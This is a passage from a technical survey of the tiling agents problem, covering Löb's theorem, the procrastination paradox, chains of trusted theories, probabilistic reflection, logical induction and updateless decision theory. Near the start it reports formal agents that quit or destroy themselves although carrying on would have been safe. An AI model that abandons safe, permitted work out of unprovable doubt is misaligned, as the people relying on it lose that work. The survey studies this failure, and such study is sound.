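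Some of this caution is useful. A reader of the workshop report objected that an agent which trusted its copies could be led to take any action just by being told that it was about to take it. The agent would reason that it only takes safe actions, so the announced action must be safe. The writer accepted the point and restricted the example to a copy that has made the decision independently, so that some version of the agent has checked the action.

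In other cases the caution is harmful. According to the workshop report, most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. *A simple model of the loebstacle* reproduces this with a sequence of agents that all reason in Peano arithmetic. Under certain conditions an agent quits, although carrying on would have been safe. It quits because it cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent, and if arithmetic were inconsistent, the next agent would accept the first option it looked at.

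### Two consequences for the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain one. They give two reasons why it has trouble rewriting itself.

To rewrite itself as another Gödel machine with the same theory, a Gödel machine has to show that the later rewrites its successor's verifier accepts will be good. It cannot do this because it cannot prove that the theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares mention that the machine could accept only successors with weaker theories, but they consider this restriction undesirable.

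This argument is weaker when the two machines would make the same later choices. The target theorem compares switching with not switching, and the present machine uses the doubtful theory too. If the machine can prove that the new version will accept the same rewrites at the same times, any harm they do is the same whether or not it switches, so the machine does not have to rule that harm out. It might therefore help to spend any saved cycles on chess and leave the searcher's pace unchanged. A rewrite that makes the searcher faster or more capable would change which rewrites the machine later accepts, so the argument still applies.

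The second reason is that the machine cannot rule out earning more by continuing to search. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and can earn at most 1 per step. It expects 600 with its present chess policy, and it has found a better policy that would earn 700 but leaves no room for the proof searcher. To prove the target theorem, it has to show that it would earn less than 700 if it kept searching. If its theory were inconsistent, every policy would have a valid proof in its favour, and the searcher might happen to find the proof for a perfect policy. The machine cannot prove that this will not happen, so it does not switch, even though the new policy would earn 100 more than it expects from its present one.

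Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback. That seems too strong when a delay loses reward that cannot be recovered later. With the lever that always gives the maximum reward, pressing from now on earns 1,000. If the machine certainly earns nothing during a step spent searching, then searching first earns at most 999, even if the theory is inconsistent and the searcher finds a perfect policy immediately. The machine can prove this without trusting itself. The second argument therefore blocks rewrites that fall short of the best possible outcome by more than the reward lost to a delay, which probably includes most of the useful ones.

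### Could the parent check each action instead?

The parent needs the fourth premise because it wants to approve all of the successor's actions at once. It could instead work out what the successor would do after each observation and prove directly that this action is at least as good as the fallback. This works in Fallenstein and Soares's model because there are finitely many observations and the successor's choice is a finite calculation, so the parent can settle each case in T without assuming that T is sound.

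Checking what a successor would do in every case would take too long. If an observation consists of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible observations, and a parent that checked 10¹⁸ per second would need some 40,000 years. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* raises a more basic objection. A parent that could check its successor's action in every situation would already know what to do in each one, so the successor would not be any smarter. Demski and colleagues make a similar criticism of one of their own results, which is that an agent that chooses its entire policy in a single calculation has no reason to modify itself. Such an agent leaves no later decisions that anyone would need to trust.

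The reply holds for a parent that does all its checking in advance. It is weaker for a parent that waits to check each proof its successor produces, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The machine cannot act on the news that its assistant has proved a theorem, even if it knows that the assistant reasons in the same theory. But it can ask for the proof and check it line by line, so it can benefit from the assistant's work even if the assistant is far cleverer.

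This arrangement is the same as the suggester-verifier agent, with the assistant as a better suggester. It has two drawbacks. The original machine can never hand over control, because it has to approve each action. It also has to read every proof in full, and Weaver notes that a theorem's proof may be astronomically long even when there is a short proof that the theorem is provable.

Amin's interpreter also pairs an untrusted proposer with a small trusted checker. A program can change the checker's rules for admitting modifications, but only if another checker one level up approves. At any given moment, some checker has to operate without approval from above.

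Checking cases separately does not give an agent a general guarantee. For example, if the statement "the number g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T" is true for a particular g, a computer can verify it. Weaver shows that T even proves that all of these statements are provable. Either a finite calculation confirms that g does not code such a proof, or g does code one, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. But a consistent T never proves that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, because that would be a proof of its own consistency. An agent can therefore know that it could prove each case and still be unable to prove the general statement that would let it act.

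## Proof-based ways around the obstacle, and the danger of too much trust

Suppose an agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press the button, or it can wait and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that waiting again does no harm. It concludes that the button will eventually be pressed in either case, so it can safely wait. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Yudkowsky described this problem, the procrastination paradox, in 2013.

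Fallenstein and Soares formalise it with their suggester-verifier agent, whose fallback here is to press. Let action 1 be pressing and action 0 be waiting. Then

EU(1) = 1
EU(0) = EU(a′), where a′ is the successor's action.

To wait, the agent needs a proof that EU(0) ≥ EU(1). Suppose it reasons in a theory with the axiom that whatever the theory proves is true. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will either press or have a proof that its action is at least as good as pressing. By the axiom, any such proof is correct, so EU(a′) ≥ 1 and therefore EU(0) ≥ 1. The verifier accepts this proof, and the agent waits.

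Löb's theorem implies that a theory with this axiom is inconsistent, but the proof for waiting doesn't use a contradiction. It goes wrong because, if every agent waits, the second equation becomes EU(0) = EU(0), which is true of any number. The real value of waiting is then 0, but the equations also allow 1. A small penalty for delay would rule that out. With EU(0) = 0.9 × EU(a′), waiting is worth at most 0.9, and waiting forever is worth 0.

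### The obstacle as a safeguard

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot infer that its successor's proof is correct from the fact that the successor has a proof. It therefore cannot justify waiting, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. They add that the informal argument for waiting depends only on trust in the successor's reasoning, and that a probabilistic system has almost the same problem.

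A remedy for the obstacle must therefore let an agent trust its successors enough to make safe rewrites, without letting it delay forever. Soundness would prevent endless delay, because if an agent waits only when a sound theory proves that some later agent will press the button, then some later agent will press it. It is hard to find sound theories that also let an agent trust the theories its successors use.

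### A chain that runs out

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares use a hierarchy in which T₀ is ZFC and each later theory adds trust in the one before. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, so it can justify the rewrite. That successor can install one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite this way.

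The chain handles the button correctly. The agents with T₇ to T₁ may each wait, because each trusts the next. The agent with T₀ has no weaker theory to pass on. If its successor would be a copy of itself, it presses the button. The delay therefore lasts at most seven steps.

The number of rewrites is limited, and each successor is also worse at mathematics than the agent that created it. The hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones, is an example. For any particular height, Peano arithmetic proves that every strategy beats all hydras of that height, but it cannot prove this for all heights at once. Peano arithmetic with one layer of trust added can prove it for all heights. An agent that gives up its last layer of trust therefore creates a successor that cannot prove this general result, although the agent could.

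Starting higher in the hierarchy only delays the problem. A theory that trusts every Tₙ sits above them all, but an agent that uses it must choose a particular Tₙ for its successor. If it chooses the millionth, the line has a million rewrites left. Any infinite starting point also runs out after finitely many rewrites, because the ordinals, which extend counting past infinity, contain no endless descending sequence.

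### An endless chain of theories

We could instead number the theories upwards, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on forever. The obvious definition of Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus trust in Tₙ₊₁. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each theory refers to a later one. But the theories in that sequence are inconsistent. Adding 1 to every index turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove this. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, and is therefore inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

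The remedy is to let a theory check each link in the chain without being able to prove that all the links hold. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, does this with a guard:

Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

where ψ(n) is the statement that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular n, a computer can check ψ(n), so Tₙ proves it and concludes that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. T₀ therefore cannot show that its own proofs carry over to T₁.

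To show that T₀ is consistent, first suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false, and the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect, so Tₙ is just Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Tₙ is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that every theory built this way in finitely many steps is consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

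Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify the contradiction, so it proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. T₀ is therefore consistent as long as ZFC is. The later theories are consistent too, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is not. Each theory's extra axiom is therefore true, and the theories are sound.

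If an agent using Tₙ knows that the next theory, Tₙ₊₁, is consistent, it can trust Tₙ₊₁'s proofs of statements of the form "for all k, a checkable property holds". If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of this form, some k would be a counterexample, and Tₙ₊₁ could verify it and so contradict itself. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time t, for every t" has this form if a computer could simulate the world. "Some agent presses the button" does not, because no amount of waiting refutes it, so consistency alone gives the agent no reason to believe a proof of it in Tₙ₊₁.

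An earlier sequence of theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft uses a similar guard but makes each theory trust the next about every statement. These theories are consistent but unsound, because they prove that some number n codes a contradiction in ZFC. An agent that uses them can argue that trust will lapse at step n, so the agent at that step will press the button. If ZFC is consistent, no such n exists, so every agent waits and the button is never pressed.

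Logicians have studied chains of this kind independently of self-modifying agents. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with a computable chain of sound theories that each prove the next consistent, and Visser with a chain that has complete but unsound trust. They also describe how far trust can extend when the theories deserve it:

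| Each theory trusts the next about statements of the form | Is there an endless chain that a program can list? |
|---|---|
| for every x, a checkable property holds | yes |
| for every x there is a y with a checkable property | yes |
| for every x there is a y such that, for every z, a checkable property holds | no |

In the second row, trust covers "some agent presses the button", but the agents still can't all wait. The theories in that chain prove no false statements of this kind, so some agent's search must end without finding a proof, and that agent presses the button. Pakhomov and Walsh proved the negative result in the third row. Chains with that much trust do exist under some definitions that no program can follow, but an agent could not use those definitions to write its successor's code.

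Each theory in Fallenstein's chain is still stronger than the next, because Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But the proof-theoretic ordinal, one standard measure of a theory's strength, stays the same from some point on, because it never rises along the chain and no sequence of ordinals can fall forever.

### Comparing utilities with "for all" statements

A safety goal fits Fallenstein's chain directly, but an agent that maximises utility has to prove that one infinite sum is at least as large as another. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility t steps after taking action a, let f be the fallback policy and let γₜ be the weight on that step. The target theorem is

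Σ γₜ EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ EU(o, f(o), t).

Fallenstein and Soares turn this into a statement about finite sums. For all j and k:

(weighted utility of a over the first j steps) + (total weight of all later steps) ≥ (weighted utility of f(o) over the first k steps).

The left side uses the best possible score of 1 for every step after the first j, and the right side uses 0 for every step after the first k. If the target theorem is true, these substitutions can only make the inequality easier to satisfy, so it holds for every j and k. If the target theorem is false, the effect of the substitutions shrinks as j and k grow, and the inequality eventually fails.

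Suppose a proposed successor would earn 0.5 per step and the fallback 0.6, with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Their true totals are 5 and 6, so the successor is worse. Over the first 20 steps, the left side of the inequality is 5.61 and the right side is 5.27, so the inequality still holds. Over the first 30 steps, the left side is 5.21 and the right side is 5.75, so it fails. A computer can check each case if the utilities, the weights and the total weight are computable fractions. An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore trust a successor's proof in Tₙ₊₁ that an action is at least as good as its fallback.

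The method requires the inequality to be ≥ rather than >. A finite calculation can confirm that one infinite sum is strictly greater than another, but it cannot always refute a false claim that it is, because the sums might be equal. The usual target theorem of a Gödel machine uses a strict inequality, so the method does not apply to it. Requiring an advantage of at least 0.01 would give the theorem the right form, but the machine would then reject smaller improvements.

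### One theory with an unknown number in it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also contains a remedy in which all the agents use the same theory. They call it parametric polymorphism. The theory, T_κ, has a name κ for some natural number but does not specify which. Its trust axiom is

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

Suppose a successor proves that an action keeps the world safe for κ steps. The parent may conclude only that the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. But the parent keeps the world safe for one step itself, so the total is κ, which is what it had to prove. Its successor can repeat the argument without moving to a weaker theory.

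Adding this axiom is safe because it is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom has no effect. If the axiom is true when κ stands for n, then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ stands for n. A proof of A(κ) therefore guarantees A(n), which is what the axiom requires when κ stands for n + 1. By induction the axiom is true for every number, and the designers can conclude that the world will stay safe for as long as they like. The agent can't draw this conclusion because it can't even prove that κ is greater than 0.

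A commenter on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a 2014 online post, explains a drawback of this approach. As far as the agent can tell, its line of successors may become inconsistent after κ steps. It builds them anyway because its goal covers only those κ steps. Designers must therefore split every goal into time steps, which suits "keep the world safe" better than "do this eventually". For the button, the goal would have to be something like "press within κ steps". Waiting fails this goal if κ is 0, so the agent presses at once.

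The post starts from a variant in which κ does not count time steps. The agents can consult a device that confirms κ is larger than any number they ask about, yet they still believe κ is finite. They therefore expect the line of trustworthy successors to end, although it never does. The post tries to correct this belief by letting κ stand for an ordinal. If an agent could confirm that κ was at least ω, the first infinite ordinal, it would know that the line was endless. If it could confirm that κ was at least ω + 1, it would also know that its successor would know this.

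The post's author later withdrew this extension because the trust axiom subtracts 1 from κ, and ω has no number just before it. The variant with finite numbers avoids this problem, but it is open to the procrastination paradox unless designers restrict it to goals whose failure always shows by some finite step. The author considers this restriction mild, but it excludes the original goal of pressing the button at some point.

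### Programs that accept chocolate

The post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to two questions that a program X may have to answer: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. To keep the problem simple, the post assumes that X can find out whether Peano arithmetic proves any given statement.

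All of the following programs say yes to chocolate. They differ in when they accept Y:

| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| never | X wins but can never improve |
| Y has exactly the same code as X | X wins but rejects a copy with one variable renamed |
| arithmetic proves that Y is a winner | X wins but rejects itself |
| arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" | X accepts every program and loses |
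| arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | X wins and accepts itself |

The third program runs into the usual obstacle. The fourth uses an idea from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs cooperate.

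The same reasoning is disastrous for choosing successors. Let W be the statement "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". If arithmetic proves W, X accepts Y. Since a winner accepts only winners, W is then true. This argument can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves "if W is provable, then W". By Löb's theorem it also proves W, and X accepts Y. X therefore accepts any Y, even a program that refuses chocolate, which makes X a loser and W trivially true.

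The fifth program avoids this by counting generations. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X cannot lose in one step. If arithmetic is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two. Then the successors can't lose in two, so X can't lose in three, and so on for any number of steps.

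The count also prevents the harmful use of Löb's theorem. Suppose X accepts Y and cannot lose in five steps. Then Y cannot lose in four, but the rule requires Y to be safe for five. This one-step gap blocks the argument, within arithmetic, that the required statement is true if it is provable.

The fifth program accepts itself, suitable modifications of itself, and every program that is provably a winner in arithmetic. Wei Dai's variant, X, accepts a program Y if it is provable in arithmetic that Y accepts chocolate and that Y accepts only successors X would accept. The post describes a program that passes the fifth rule but fails Dai's. Neither rule compares how useful the successors are, so a winner may replace itself with a program that can do nothing except accept chocolate.

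### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (James Payor, 2025) uses the same two questions but changes what the program has to prove. In the ordinary definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. To prove itself good, a program that relies on proofs must prove that "if there is a proof that Y is good, then Y is good", and Löb's theorem prevents this.

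Payor's new definition calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors for which there is a proof that they are good in this new sense. The definition mentions itself only inside "there is a proof that", so the method behind Gödel's sentence can make it precise. Now let a program accept Y exactly when there is a proof that Y is good. To show that the program is good, we need

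if there is a proof that Y is good, then there is a proof that Y is good.

This is trivially true, so the program can prove that it is good and will accept itself. It also accepts the ordinary version and every successor that the ordinary version would have accepted. People who believe the theory is sound can then conclude that the whole line will take the chocolate, but the program cannot reach that conclusion itself.

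Small changes to the successor can break the result. For example, Payor's program rejects a successor that accepts Y when there is a proof that Y is provably good. Approving that successor would require going from "it is provable that Y is provably good" to "Y is provably good", and Löb's theorem blocks this step as well. Payor suspects that the underlying problem is using a proof of fixed length to show that later proofs of any length can be trusted. He calls his remedy brittle and notes that someone had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

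Whether Payor's method works also depends on the goal. For the button, an agent would count as good if it presses, or if it waits and there is a proof that its successor is good. An agent that waits if such a proof exists and presses otherwise is good by construction. It can therefore prove that its identical successor is good, so it waits forever. This can happen because each agent can pass the whole task to the next. With chocolate, every program has to do its own part, so any failure happens at a definite step.

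### Successors with stronger axioms

None of these remedies lets an agent prove that a successor with a stronger theory is trustworthy. Suppose T′ adds axioms to T. T can prove that if T′ is consistent, so is T. A proof in T that T′ is consistent would therefore yield a proof in T of T's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The stronger theory has the same limitation, and it also leaves some truths unproved.

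An agent can write such a successor by adding Con(T), which takes one line of code. But if T is sound, adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" also gives a consistent theory, and T cannot prove which addition is true. The agent could let the suggester use T′ to look for ideas while the verifier still checks proofs in T. This is safe if T is sound, but it limits the agent to actions that T can justify.

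*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) reaches a related conclusion about one theoretical type of intelligence. Under idealised assumptions, an artificial general intelligence cannot create one that is more intelligent in this sense "without outside help". Designers or another agent could help by supplying additional axioms, but the system receiving them would have to trust their source.

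*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the requirement that the old theory certify the new one. It objects that a Gödel machine can never get beyond what follows from its initial axioms. This is largely correct for mathematics, though the machine also learns facts by recording its inputs. In the proposed design, a successor must preserve its predecessor's valid reasoning and settle at least one question that its predecessor could not.

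These conditions are too weak to make a successor trustworthy. When T is sound, the theory T plus "T is inconsistent" meets both conditions. It keeps every proof in T and settles whether T is consistent, but gives the wrong answer. Hegelich and colleagues accept that an extension may fail or introduce inconsistencies, and they have a higher level of the system choose among the candidates. That level then needs some reason to prefer a true axiom to a false one, which is the original problem again.

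Their paper also contains a result about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. According to this result, a system with a fixed description, fixed rules and a fixed starting state cannot keep generating information that has no shorter description. For a program that runs without input, this follows because anyone can reconstruct its history from its code and the number of steps it has taken. If the code is 10,000 bits long, specifying a trillion steps adds only about 40 bits.

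The paper's wider claims don't follow from this. A short program can list every theorem of Peano arithmetic, so a fixed system's output can have a short description and still include very difficult mathematics. An agent that observes its environment also receives information that wasn't in its code. Hegelich and colleagues also argue that unresolved ambiguity drives intelligence and that the main approaches to general AI have reached a dead end. They describe their laws of intelligent systems as design interpretations and use Gödel's theorems as an engineering heuristic, so these arguments need evidence from working systems.

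## Trusting a successor with probabilities instead of proofs

A proof-based agent cannot ignore even a slight doubt about its successor's reasoning, because Löb's theorem keeps it from proving the doubt unfounded. An agent that uses probabilities can include the doubt in its calculation. Suppose the chess program wins 60% of its games and is 99% sure that a new version reasons soundly. The new version will win 70% of its games if its reasoning is sound and none if it isn't. Its expected win rate is 0.99 × 0.7 = 69.3%, so the program installs it.

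According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. He did not prove that any agent that reasons this way would keep its properties. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) writes that he has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He considers maximising expected value a better picture of agency than proving every action safe.

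The 99% in the example is a probability about the outcome of a line of reasoning. If the successor reasons as the program does, the 99% is also partly a probability about the program's own probabilities. Ordinary probability theory gives little help in calculating either kind. It assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from the agent's assumptions, as if the agent had already worked out every consequence, and it has no standard way for a statement to refer to its own probability.

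### Statements about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tackled the second problem in 2013. Let P(A) be the probability that a system gives to the statement A, and let the system's language include a symbol for P. Ideally the system would know all its own probabilities exactly, but a relative of Gödel's sentence rules this out. Let D be a statement for which the system proves

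D if and only if P(D) < 0.5.

If the system knew that P(D) was 0.3, it would be certain of D, so P(D) would be 1. If it knew that P(D) was 0.8, it would be certain that D is false, so P(D) would be 0. A value of 0.5 fails too, because the system would also be certain that D is false if it knew that P(D) was exactly 0.5.

The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues asks for slightly less. For every statement A and all fractions a and b,

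if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(A) < b) = 1.

With this version, P(D) can be 0.5. The system is certain that P(D) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of fractions on either side of 0.5, but it assigns only a 50% chance that P(D) is below 0.5. Its beliefs about its own probabilities are therefore accurate to within any positive margin, however small. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities with this property exist for any consistent theory, but their proof gives no practical way to calculate them.

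The principle leaves some probabilities open. For example, if K is true exactly when P(K) > 0.5, then P(K) can be 0 or 1. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question for Henkin's sentence by showing that a theory always proves it. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, an online post, describes a failed attempt to prove a probabilistic counterpart that would settle sentences like K.

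### The unpressed button again

Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox returns in this system. The example is a numbered sequence of agents in which agent n presses the button only if P(Lₙ) is below 1, where Lₙ is the statement "some agent after agent n presses the button".

Suppose P(Lₙ) is below 1 for some n. If an agent after n + 1 presses, then an agent after n presses, so P(Lₙ₊₁) is no higher than P(Lₙ) and is also below 1. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(Lₙ₊₁) is below 1. It is therefore certain that agent n + 1 will press, and so certain of Lₙ, which contradicts the assumption. So P(Lₙ) must be 1 for every n, and nobody presses the button. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 doesn't help, because the same argument still applies.

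The tiny error in the reflection principle allows every agent to be certain of a false statement. The true value of each P(Lₙ) is 1, but the agents cannot be certain of that. They believe instead that some later agent's probability falls short of 1 by less than any positive fraction, and that this agent will therefore press.

The post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives a similar failure for agents that consult reflective oracles, hypothetical devices from Christiano's work. It also reports Fallenstein's suggestion to allow only utility functions on which sufficiently late actions have little effect, such as those that penalize each step of delay. Such a penalty also rules out endless waiting in the proof-based version. In the comments, one reader doubts that correct answers to infinite problems matter much, and another points out that in a finite universe somebody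 would press the button.

### Prices that no fast trader can beat

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues tackled the first problem, uncertainty about what follows from what. *Logical induction incomplete*, an online guide to their paper, explains that logic alone offers only "proved", "disproved" and "don't know yet", while mathematicians often have good guesses long before they have a proof. Logical induction is an algorithm that makes such guesses and refines them as it runs.

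The algorithm sets prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. Each day the algorithm publishes new prices while a separate program adds to a growing list of proved theorems. The traders are all the programs that run in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. The prices must not let any of these traders make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

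Traders might bet on the statement "this digit of π is a 7" for a series of digits that none of them can calculate in time. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share in each statement. Assuming that the digits are as patternless as they look, the trader would pay out $1 about a tenth of the time and gain 20 cents per share on average, so its total profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents. To find such prices, the algorithm simulates more and more traders and looks each day for prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. This search always finishes, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

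The same kind of argument gives the inductor a form of self-trust. Take a statement A and a later day on which the inductor will have thought longer. Roughly, if we tell the inductor that its price for A on that day will be above p, it will value A at p or more today:

P_today(A, given P_later(A) > p) ≥ p, approximately.

If the left side were 0.7 and p were 0.9, a trader could buy at 70 cents and later sell at 90. The formal theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one, because a sharp cut-off fails for statements like D. The theorem also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't show how far the inductor trusts itself on any particular day.

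### From trusting later prices to trusting a program

Choosing a successor takes more than this, because the successor may be a different program. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions on each turn. Consider letting some other polynomial-time program choose the next k actions before the agent resumes control. As the turns go by, the gain the agent expects from this falls to zero or below, so the agent comes to prefer its own choices. (The comparison needs rescaling, because later actions have less and less effect on total utility.)

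The proof works only if the agent can work out in advance what the other program would do. The program therefore can't react to its surroundings or consult the agent's prices, and k must stay fixed. An agent that trusts only what it can simulate does not meet the Vingean principle.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a later online post, tries to do better and compares its approach with a list of nine obstacles that came out of Eisenstat's proof. Two of the nine are nearly the same and share a row here:

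| Obstacle | How the later attempt handles it |
|---|---|
| If utility depends only on actions, the agent ignores the fact that others may predict it | It values an action on the supposition that the agent takes it |
| Long sequences of actions are so improbable that estimates based on them are unstable | It looks only one step ahead |
| The agent needs a way to refer to itself that survives a rewrite | It refers to the whole chain of programs, each chosen by the one before |
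| A later version may have forgotten what the present one knows | Unsolved |
| The agent trusts only programs whose actions it can spell out in advance | Partly solved, because it needs the other program's next move only when it has to act |
| Some environments punish one particular kind of agent | It assumes there are none |
| The agent gets no feedback on rewrites it does not make | Partly solved, by assuming that the environment reacts only to actions |
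| Small doubts add up over a long chain of successors | Unsolved, because it assumes exact equalities |

The last row matters even for an agent that trusts itself highly. If the agent is 99.9% sure that each step will be good, and its doubts about the steps are independent, it assigns only about a 37% chance to a thousand good steps in a row.

The post concludes that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors of the same kind if four conditions hold. The environment must be fair, the agent must trust its next version's estimates, and it must value "I take an action" the same as the particular action it will take. It must also be able to copy any move a rival program would make. For example, in an environment that rewards a dance, an agent that only half remembers the steps may gain by turning itself into a program that knows them. But if it can look up that program's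 next step, it can dance without changing how it chooses.

The argument fails if the agent sometimes acts at random to explore. But without exploration, it has no sound basis for estimating the value of actions it never takes. A commenter also objected to the condition about trusting later estimates, and the post's writer became less confident that it holds in general.

### Choosing as if in advance

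Demski and colleagues prove their tiling theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have chosen to commit to before it learned what situation it was in, which removes a common motive for self-modification.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100 if you would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. But once you know the coin landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

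In symbols, let π(o) be the agent's action after the observation o, which includes anything it remembers. The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses

π(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π(o) = a).

E is the expected utility under the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before observing anything. The agent considers one observation at a time and is uncertain about how it would respond to others. UDT 1.1 instead chooses its responses to all observations in a single calculation.

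Planning for one observation at a time can go wrong, as Demski and colleagues show with a game. An agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and then presses again. It knows the rules and whether it is on its first or second try. It wins $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. Suppose we add a third option on the first try: press green and rewrite yourself to press green on the second try as well. The value of each option depends on what the agent expects of its later self:

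| Chance of red on the second try | Green | Red | Green with the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| 50% | $5 | $2.50 | $10 |
| 80% | $2 | $4 | $10 |

In the first row, the agent trusts itself completely and gains nothing from the rewrite. In the other rows, the agent strictly prefers the rewrite.

### The theorem of 2025

The main theorem of Demski and colleagues gives conditions that guarantee the first row. For every observation o and every self-modifying action m available there,

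E(u | π(o) = m) ≤ max E(u | π(o) = a),

where the maximum is over the actions a that do not modify the agent. So a UDT 1.0 agent has no strict preference for modifying itself. In the button game, the proof goes as follows:

1. Green with the rewrite is worth the same as pressing green twice, which is $10. This is *fine-grained fairness*.
2. No pair of presses is worth more than the best pair, which here is also worth $10.
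3. Let the agent suppose only that its second press will be "whichever button belongs to the best pair", without naming the button. Its best first press is then worth at least $10. This is *faith in joint argmax* ("argmax" means the option with the highest value).
4. The button that belongs to the best pair is also the one that looks best when the agent considers the second try separately. This is *action coordination*.
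5. The agent is certain that on the second try it will press whichever button looks best. This is *knowledge of the decision procedure*. The supposition in step 3 therefore tells it nothing new, and its best ordinary first press is worth at least $10 without any supposition.

The agent doesn't need to know that its second press will be green, only that the press will follow from its own rule, so in this respect the theorem meets the Vingean principle. A simpler theorem in the paper assumes that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent then trusts itself by assumption rather than because of how it makes decisions.

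### What happens when an assumption fails

Fairness fails if the experimenter pays a $3 bonus to any agent that rewrites itself, since the rewrite is then worth $13. Every tiling theorem needs some assumption like fairness, because an environment could always reward agents for changing. Fairness serves much the same purpose as modification independence in the work of Everitt and colleagues.

Action coordination fails if the agent thinks its other self is too likely to choose red. On the second try, green has an expected value of 10 × (1 − r) and red has an expected value of 5r, where r is the probability that the first press was red. If r is above two thirds, red has the higher expected value, even though pressing red twice is worth only 5 and pressing green twice is worth 10. An agent that foresees this on its first try will want the rewrite.

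A small doubt about the decision procedure has a similar effect. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a fault will make it press red on the second try, ordinary green is worth $9.90. The rewrite is still worth $10, because in the model every rewrite is certain to work. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, that drops this assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

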